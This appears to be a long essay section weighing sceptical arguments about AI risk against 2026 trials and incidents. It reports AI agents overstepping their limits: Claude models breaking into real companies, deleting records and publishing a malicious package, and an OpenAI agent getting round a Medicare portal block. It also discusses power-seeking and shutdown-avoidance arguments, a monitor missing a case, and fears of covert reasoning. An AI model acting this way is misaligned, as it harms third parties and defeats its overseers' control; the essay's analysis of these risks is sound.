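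Part of the reason is technical. In September 2026 LeCun told an audience in Paris that language models are very limited and not a viable route to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). In his view, they lack a world model, an internal representation of one's surroundings that can predict what will happen next. Somebody about to slide a full cup across a table can foresee whether it will spill. A system with a good world model can plan in the same way, by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the one that comes closest to its goal. LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

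LeCun has a commercial interest in this claim, just as the heads of language-model companies have one in the opposite claim. The tests described earlier give it some support, because models were weak at reading pictures and at judging whether a filmed event was physically possible. But GPT-6 Astra built what amounted to a small world model to predict the guards' patrols in a maze game, though it had to do so in code. LeCun's claim is therefore more convincing for a robot in a kitchen than for an agent in a computer network, where most of what happens is already text.

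LeCun also argues that the urge to dominate is a biological trait and doesn't come with intelligence, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French news report. If so, a machine could become very intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini, blaming OpenAI for putting them in a leaky, badly designed sandbox, a closed environment that should have contained them. He called such incidents "totally preventable". That may well be true, but his explanation counts against step 4. If LeCun is right, the agents broke into another company without any urge to dominate and without the world model that language models supposedly lack. The agents' limitations don't protect against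 another break-in, so preventing one depends on how careful companies are.

LeCun's argument is a reason to doubt that language models alone will become superintelligent. It somewhat supports the view that AI will not take over soon, but gives very little reason to think AI will do no serious harm.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith, whose estimates of the brain's computing power appeared earlier, has also tried to say what an AI system would need in order to take power from people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives three conditions:

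- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power would lead to. It could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it would use the answer in its plans.

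None of the conditions concerns energy or likeness to people. Carlsmith says a system could meet them even if it is not AGI or a superintelligence and cannot learn after training. It could also consist of many smaller systems working together.

AlphaGo meets the planning condition because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because that model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to achieve a goal of its own.

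Carlsmith deliberately set these conditions low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, so they are more useful for ruling out a takeover than for showing that one is near. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That is harder to say of the agent that worked on a software project for 15 days, though such a project doesn't show whether the agent understands the effects of gaining power over people.

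Carlsmith and LeCun reach different conclusions, but both think dangerous planning requires a model of the world. They disagree about how to tell whether a system has one. Carlsmith says it does if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner, whatever happens inside it. By that standard, LeCun would have to show that language models plan badly in practice, not just that they learn to predict words.

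They disagree more sharply about drives. Carlsmith expects a capable planner to seek power even without an evolved urge to do so, because power is useful for almost any objective. For example, an agent running a long calculation will finish sooner with more computers and won't finish at all if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off.

This argument is weaker for small tasks, since an agent that only has to book a flight gains almost nothing from controlling a data centre. Carlsmith also allows that a system may have goals only while it is working on a task. And developers have far more control over what they build than chimpanzees had over human evolution. Carlsmith took such doubts into account in 2021 when estimating a 5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would permanently destroy humanity's prospects by 2070, and had raised the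 estimate to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

The exchange bears mainly on whether AI could take over. AI's lack of human feelings or human-like thinking doesn't rule that out, but clearly failing to meet even one of Carlsmith's conditions would largely rule it out. AI wouldn't have to meet the conditions to cause serious harm. Carlsmith writes that AI systems that don't seek power could still do a lot of damage, although people could contain it more easily because the systems wouldn't resist.

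### When a person supplies the rest

A commentary from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, asks what it means in practice for AI to be better than most people at most things if it has no will of its own. Such a system can't notice that a problem needs solving and want to solve it. This is a real limit on an AI system left to itself, but most AI systems have users, and a user who wants revenge or a ransom can choose the problem and direct the system to solve it.

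Users can also make up for a model's other weaknesses by remembering last week's attempt, looking at a picture that the model has misread, opening a bank account or going to the post office. The system may then need to be much better, faster or more patient than its user at only one or two skills. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) argues that present models need neither consciousness nor human-like intent to break a goal into tasks, use outside resources and adapt to feedback, even without a user at every step. The column agrees with sceptics that the models are unreliable and use a lot of resources.

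Powell thinks recent AI results in mathematics show "condensed energy and channeled brute force" rather than intelligence. That distinction may be interesting in mathematics, but it matters little to the victim of an attack. A program can break into an account by trying a billion passwords without understanding anything about its target.

A human partner doesn't remove every obstacle. Somebody who wants to make a dangerous virus still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. If a person has to check every step, the work also goes only as fast as that person can check it. How much AI helps depends on who is using it, because an expert may be stuck on a single step while a novice needs help with all of them. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much access to AI improves a person's success at a task. They have to measure it directly because they can't infer it from a list of the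 things AI does badly.

Human help matters most to the claim that AI will do no serious harm soon, because anyone defending that claim has to consider what a person and an AI system could do together. It matters less to arguments about an AI takeover, because the system would have to act against people's wishes, although it might persuade or pay some of them to help.

### Slow adoption and the difference between ability and power

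The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for calm without assuming that AI is weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because each stage of the process can only happen so fast. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

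The sceptical argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) assumes that AI abilities may keep improving rapidly. Unlike most sceptical arguments, it therefore doesn't become weaker whenever a new model passes a test that older ones failed. The paper even criticises readers who came round to its view after GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product's quality has no bearing on how quickly institutions change.

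Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of slow uptake. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. The figures about AI are now old, and Nautilus' *How to Tame AI’s Voracious Appetite for Energy* reports that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by March 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a count of users doesn't show how much people use AI or what they use it for.

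Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A system can't get round a regulation or speed up a court by improving its own design. They also don't accept that AI will leave people behind in most kinds of thinking, because people can use AI too. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was not about biology. They think well-trained teams with simple tools can already get most of the accuracy available in forecasting, unlike in chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine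 a decisive advantage.

Carlsmith concedes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that a human alone and without education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of our power comes from culture, tools and organisation. But Carlsmith adds that AI agents could also form groups and use technology. An agent may get much of the power it needs from people who give it passwords and a budget.

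The argument's weak point is that slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. If a hospital takes ten years to approve an AI system for diagnosis, that doesn't slow down a hacker using AI. The hospital may even be easier to attack, because an institution that is slow to adopt new tools is probably slow to adopt new defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted much of this criticism. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar cases, they say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. Their 2025 guide had said that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that we therefore need not worry so much about the speed of development.

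They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without first giving it good values did not seem "particularly hard". They now call control an unsolved problem that needs more research.

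Kapoor and Narayanan still defend the rest of their framework. They expect trouble to grow gradually enough for society to react, which fits the fact that the incidents became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They want governments and companies to build defences against specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, rather than treat every rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe. *AI is not normal technology*, an online reply to the original essay, grants that adoption may be slow. Its disagreement is largely about the word "normal", which it doubts should apply to a technology that might change what it means to be human.

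Their argument remains a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, because an AI system would have to overcome many obstacles that cleverness alone doesn't remove. It gives little indication of when superintelligence might arrive, since they regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. It no longer supports the conclusion that AI will do no serious harm soon. They now think agents are likely enough to make widespread cyberattacks possible soon that urgent action is needed.

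### The Persuasion article

In 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published a reply to Andrea Miotti, who had called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The reply argues that it makes little sense to speak of machines overtaking us, because intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and covers many separate skills. On this view, a machine that passes the bar exam has mostly shown that it can recall the law, which is different from doing a lawyer's daily work.

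This is a fair criticism of anyone who puts people and machines on a single scale. It doesn't affect Carlsmith's conditions, which require only that a system beat the best people at certain tasks. Researchers can measure that without defining intelligence, for example by counting how many computer networks an agent can break into.

The article next discusses self-improvement. It describes AI that writes programs as the latest step in a progression from the first programming languages to instructions in plain English, and says that almost every process eventually stops improving. That is probably true of AI, but a process can level off far above human ability, as chess programs show, so we would need to know where the limit is before taking comfort from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect obstacles outside the AI system to limit self-improvement, but they admit that their whole thesis is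 more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

The article accepts that somebody could use AI to design a deadly and highly contagious virus, but replies that this risk exists without AI and that the same systems might help to produce vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. But an attacker has to succeed only once, while a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute before it protects many people. AI could therefore do far more good than harm overall and still make a very large disaster more likely.

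The article also reassures readers that they can click on a chatbot's "thinking" display and inspect its reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan report that safety researchers fear agents will learn to reason covertly, in which case the display would be of little help in the situations where people most needed it.

These objections count against the prediction that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and so against the early arrival of superintelligence and any takeover that depends on it. They aren't evidence that serious harm is unlikely. The article itself says that AI can be dangerous and that independent experts should test and approve the more powerful systems.

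### Cost per unit of ability

Christopher Butler's October 2026 essay, *What it costs to think*, makes efficiency the central issue. In a passage quoted in Raven's *the thing we are frightened of is not close to the thing we already have* (2026), Butler points out that the world already has more than eight billion brains that learn from almost no data, repair themselves while running and last for decades on 20 watts each. Butler argues that the cost per unit of ability will decide what AI becomes, and that by this measure AI is nowhere near the brain.

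Cost affects how widely people use a technology, but nobody can buy human thought for the price of the brain's energy. At the American household price of 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts cost about a third of a cent an hour, while a worker might cost $25 an hour. A worker can also refuse to help with a crime, or report it. So for somebody planning harm, the relevant comparison is between the price of running the machine and the price of finding skilled people willing to do the same work.

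Suppose a system thinks as well and as fast as a skilled person, but uses a thousand times as much power as a brain:

20 watts × 1,000 = 20,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed 1.4 kilowatts for each AI chip, including cooling, so this system would run on about 14 chips. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour they assumed, the electricity would cost $1.40 an hour. Renting all 14 chips would cost $35 an hour at their upper figure, which works out at $2.50 per chip. The table shows what larger numbers of copies would need. Its data centre sizes (100 megawatts for an older one, a gigawatt for a new one) come from Nautilus, and its figure for American generating capacity is the 1.2 terawatts given earlier.

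| Copies running at once | Power | Roughly equal to | Chip rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 kilowatts | 14 AI chips | $840 |
| 5,000 | 100 megawatts | An older data centre | $4.2 million |
| 50,000 | 1 gigawatt | A large new data centre | $42 million |
| 100 million | 2 terawatts | 1.7 times US capacity | $84 billion |
| 8 billion | 160 terawatts | 130 times US capacity | $6.7 trillion |

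At this efficiency, nobody could give each person on Earth a machine mind, or use the present American grid to replace 100 million workers. The system couldn't run on a phone or in a small robot, and it would drain a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery in three hours. At $35 an hour, it would cost more than the $25-an-hour worker, so most employers would have little reason to switch.

But one copy could work day and night for a week for about $5,900, which many criminals could afford. A thousand copies could work for a month for about $25 million, a small sum for a government. The owner doesn't have to train each copy. The copies do share the same flaws, a weakness that a team of different people wouldn't have. Mail & Guardian also treats this as a danger, because connected agents could amplify one another's errors at machine speed.

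The example assumes that somebody has built such a capable system, which remains uncertain. It is also less favorable to machines than the measurements of short chat answers are.

High running costs are strong evidence against a superintelligence made up of billions of separate minds, but weaker evidence against a takeover, because tens of thousands of copies would fit in one building. People would at least know where that building was, though, and might be able to cut its power. High running costs protect us from serious harm only when the harm requires a lot of machine labour and the attacker is short of money.

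### Could inefficiency be a reason for more concern?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the efficiency gap between brains and machines should make us more worried about AI. Because the brain is far more efficient than present AI, he reasoned, a much better method must be possible, and AI's abilities could jump suddenly if somebody finds it.

The jump could be sudden because the computers would already exist. In the 20-kilowatt example, a gigawatt data centre runs 50,000 copies. If a new method needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith considers probably enough to match a brain, each copy could run on one 1.4-kilowatt chip, and the same data centre could run about 700,000. Running 50 million would require hardware as efficient as the brain, which would take new factories as well as new ideas. A software discovery could therefore multiply the number of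 machine workers about 14 times within weeks, but most of the remaining gain would come slowly.

*Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* is an online essay whose writer agrees that the shortage is one of knowledge. In a discussion of the essay, the writer says that if we knew what remains to be learned about the brain, about a thousand graphics processors could already run a thousand brain-sized agents at around a kilowatt each. That would be wasteful compared with the brain, but cheap enough to use.

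The brain is evidence that efficient intelligence can exist, but engineers may take decades to find out how to build it. Evolution's success limits how hard the problem can be, but only very loosely, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to work with. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms, and say that self-improving AI faces many more basic research problems than they themselves had realised.

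Better hardware may also be slow to arrive. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) describes a computer that would calculate with random heat fluctuations instead of suppressing them. Its designers, from the company Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, say it could make certain AI calculations up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient. So far they have only described and simulated it, and a commercial chip seems to be years away.

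"Decades" is still a guess, because nobody can reliably predict when a discovery will come. This is awkward for sceptics such as LeCun, who finds language models reassuring because they lack world models, yet runs a company, AMI Labs, that is trying to build AI with them. If AMI Labs succeeds, LeCun will lose the argument from missing abilities and be left with the arguments that machines don't want power and that engineers can keep them under control.

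Inefficiency can therefore be a reason to expect slower progress with present methods, but also to be less sure of that forecast, because someone might find a better method. A sudden gain would especially undermine Kapoor and Narayanan's hope that dangerous behaviour will appear while agents are still clumsy, since capable agents might follow very soon after. This possibility should lower our confidence that superintelligence and an AI takeover are far off, though it is hard to say by how much. The risk of serious harm from existing systems does not depend on whether anyone finds a better method.

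## Trials and incidents that bear on harm

In mid-2025, access to AI models did not significantly help beginners complete a series of virus-making tasks in a laboratory. By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into several organisations' computer systems during tests, and models had helped researchers find serious weaknesses in the software and mathematics that protect the internet. The known damage has mostly been small. The models' missing abilities help to explain this in the laboratory, but a missing ability made harm more likely in the break-ins.

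### A laboratory trial with beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

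The five tasks represented the steps needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, and that virus is not known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

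The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | 95 per cent interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
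| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| Central tasks, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Only the result for regular attenders meets that threshold. The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines all five tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this model after the trial because so few people had finished the hardest tasks. If the estimate of 1.32 is right, about two more beginners in every hundred would complete the central tasks with AI than without it.

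A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence that these models didn't make beginners several times more likely to succeed.

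The trial also suggests that experts had overestimated how much help beginners would get. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. But beginners did better than expected at growing cells, which was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher. More than half of the internet group managed it.

### What the models lacked in the laboratory

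The models could not do the physical work, much of which depended on touch and on seeing whether cells looked healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique. Participants in the AI group could have sent the models photographs of their work, but 40 per cent never did. The models also made mistakes with material they should have handled better, often producing incorrect DNA sequences and recommending the wrong chemicals. A beginner may not know enough to notice such mistakes.

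These weaknesses probably held people back, so the trial supports the sceptical argument better than any of the later incidents. But it doesn't show that experts would get as little help. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, which would explain why other studies have found AI useful to scientists.

In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt to make a weapon. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In other ways it was harder, because they couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks.

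The study's most important limitation is the age of the models. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. All are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer biology tools that make far fewer errors with genetic sequences. Developers can probably fix such errors sooner than they can build AI that does the manual work. The mid-2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much AI would help a beginner with planning and design today, though it may still be informative about the manual work.

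### Developers' judgements about newer models

The public evidence on newer models comes mainly from their developers' own assessments. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make chemical or biological weapons, though it was uncertain. In July, Anthropic treated the more capable Claude Opus 5 as having reached its threshold for help in making known kinds of weapon, but not the next threshold up.

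Anthropic's decision is consistent with the trial because Hong and colleagues counted how many beginners succeeded with older models, while Anthropic was deciding what precautions a newer model needed. A company can treat a model as dangerous without having shown that anyone could make a weapon with it.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down such risks, so its finding that Opus 5 had reached a threshold is more credible than its reassurances. Even so, the finding is weak evidence of how much a particular person would benefit. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would provide much better evidence.

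Safeguards also affect how much of a model's ability reaches the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. If those safeguards work, a Fable user may get less help with a dangerous project than the participants got from weaker models without filters.

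### Claude models that broke into real systems

Developers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such exercises in four cases. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. According to TechSpot, the mistake came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

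- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but attacked it anyway, because it had the same name as the fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. TechSpot reports that the database held several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
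- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

The models had ample technical skill, but they lacked the judgement to recognise that the exercise had gone wrong and that they should stop. This gap in ability helped to cause the harm. A human tester who found a real company's customer records would probably have stopped and called somebody.

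It is less clear whether the models failed to understand the situation or discounted what they understood. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, covered the first three cases. Anthropic thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models often wrote in their reasoning, but it changed its view after further experiments.

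In one experiment, researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it went on attacking in most of the reruns.

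Some of Anthropic's findings are reassuring. Each case involved one copy of a model trying to complete its assigned exercise, and none pursued another goal or tried to hide what it had done. The models were running without the safeguards that protect the public versions, and Anthropic found that one set of these would have blocked the three main attacks. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour in a real system remains uncertain.

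But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that models would behave this badly. One type of monitor it has since developed would still have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the case as having no real stakes.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection doesn't explain every incident of this kind. OpenAI has also reported that its own models reached the public internet through a misconfigured test.

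### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had given it a research question about spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. When the site would not provide certain information, the agent found a way around the block.

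An OpenAI agent read parts of the Medicare web portal's program files, obtained a list of file names and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

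The delay in reporting the break-in caused almost as much anger as the break-in itself. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another nine days. OpenAI said it needed the time to check the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and whether the agent's actions broke the law. It also began asking why its own systems had missed the breach.

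Here too the agent had more technical skill than judgement. Most human researchers who couldn't get a figure would have requested access or reported that it wasn't available, and few would have known how to break in. The breach required both the agent's skill and its poor judgement. If developers improve agents' technical skills faster than their judgement, this kind of harm could become more common even while agents remain worse than people at many things.

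The damage was low because the portal contained only statistics and no patient records, which had little to do with the agent's limitations. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches that affected 9.5 million customers of a telephone company, 9.7 million of a health insurer and 12.9 million users of a prescription service. The Medicare breach was trivial by comparison. It is still worrying because it resulted from an ordinary research request, whereas Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that its models were following instructions to carry out a cyberattack.

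### The flaws in PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the world's websites. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI.

The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about the underlying problem since at least 2024 but had not found a practical solution, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and found a way to exploit the problem by 11 August. So people using AI did in less than two weeks what people without it had not done in two years. A repair took another two months.

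Daniel Card, a security consultant, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that the AI system had help from a person, who decided where to look, guided by a similar bug from 2004. An expert could supply whatever judgement the model lacked about where to search.

People without that expertise did much worse. When details leaked before the planned release, many tried to attack websites with programs written by AI. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that people who didn't know enough to make the programs work had used AI to generate a large share of those published. Beginners in the biology trial similarly couldn't correct the models' mistakes. Two cases are limited evidence, but both suggest that in 2025 and 2026 AI's weaknesses protected us better from amateurs than from experts.

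The direct damage was much smaller than many people had feared. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes the first confirmed cases, in which attackers got into 25 servers, some reportedly belonging to organisations linked to the US government. To succeed, attackers needed details of the target that are hard to discover from outside, and most of the known victims had left a management page open to the internet.

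Precautions also caused considerable disruption. Government services in several countries went offline, as did parts of Wikipedia and the website where Australia's cybersecurity agency publishes its advice.

The final damage may also turn out to be larger. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. Amazon had detected attempted attacks four days before the flaws became public, so some attackers may already have known about them.

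It is hard to say whether AI made people safer in this case. It helped defenders repair a dangerous flaw, but Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that nobody would have worked out how to exploit the flaw without AI. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws, and he sees no sign that this share is rising. But he says working attack methods now appear within hours or days, when they used to take a month or two. Even if the share stays constant, there could be many more attacks, because AI is increasing the number of known flaws. OpenAI expects similar discoveries to "increase sharply in the coming months", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

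### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. Each company made its discovery independently, during testing. Because the problem lies in the mathematics and not in anybody's code, it has always existed, and fixing a programming error won't remove it.

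The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US government's newer standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change.

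No missing human ability clearly made a difference here. The models' high running costs and their trouble with pictures and memory don't protect a cipher from being broken.

Nobody has reported any harm from these weaknesses. The companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, so others may find the same weaknesses and be less careful. New standards can't protect old encrypted messages if somebody has recorded them and later learns how to break the encryption.

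The companies did not name the affected systems or explain how much easier an attack would become, so outsiders can't judge the size of the danger from the announcement. It does show that AI can find weaknesses in mathematics that a great many people rely on. Anyone who argues that AI's limits will prevent serious harm has to explain why the next weakness will also be found by someone who wants to fix it.

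### Two readings of the small damage

A sceptic can fairly point out that these systems had remarkable opportunities and did little with them. Claude models ran for 10 to 34 hours at a time, without safeguards and with open internet access, and never strayed from the exercise. The Medicare agent took some file names and statistics. Attackers had a flaw that potentially affected most of the world's websites, but are known to have broken into only a few dozen servers. The worst predictions about each case have not come true, which is a good reason to be cautious about similar ones.

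On the alternative reading, the damage was small for reasons unrelated to AI's failure to think like a person. In the Medicare case, the database held nothing very sensitive. In the PHP case, defenders found the flaws first and attackers faced technical obstacles. In the cryptography case, the people who made the discovery chose to keep it secret. The small damage therefore doesn't support step 4 of the sceptical argument, that serious danger requires something AI lacks.

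The protections are nonetheless real, and many will last. Institutions keep sensitive data separate from public data, and software engineers fix flaws. Someone could reject step 4 and still expect only modest harm because society has many such defences. That position is stronger than the usual sceptical argument, but it makes safety depend on defenders staying ahead of attackers. Help Net Security points out that defenders will have less time to prepare if the AI tools available to attackers are close behind the ones that find the flaws.

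The developers' surprise is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. OpenAI said its models had taken actions "we did not intend", and the company took almost two months to discover the Medicare breach. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It says the behaviour was a more severe form of problems it already knew about. That makes the incidents somewhat less alarming, but it also means that knowing about the problems didn't allow the company to predict how serious they would become.

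### Why incidents can't give a rate

We can't work out how often AI causes harm from lists of incidents, because they give neither the total number of harmful events nor the number of opportunities for harm.

Incident reports cover only events that somebody noticed and decided to publish. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, but that search missed the set of records containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in more detail, and found no other case as serious. Most organisations can't run such a search, and Australia didn't notice the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. Companies also don't have to follow a common rule about what to report. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says neither it nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting such behaviour.

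Differences in testing and disclosure can distort comparisons between companies. A company that searches carefully for problems and publishes everything it finds will appear more dangerous than one that never looks. Lists based on developers' tests also leave out most deliberate misuse, because people who use AI for crime have good reason not to report it.

The number of opportunities is just as uncertain, even when a company publishes its figures. The Claude incidents involved seven runs, about one in 69 million of the records that Anthropic searched. But many of those records came from tasks in which the model had no chance to attack anyone. Anthropic found six of the runs among the 141,000 cybersecurity records, where it thought internet access was possible, which is about one in 23,500. In a simulation designed to recreate the conditions of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful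 action four times out of five.

All three figures are correct, but they don't measure how often a model will do serious damage in ordinary use. That depends on how often people put agents in situations like these, which nobody has measured, and on how well the safeguards in public versions work. Models also change every few months, so a rate calculated for one may not apply to its successor.

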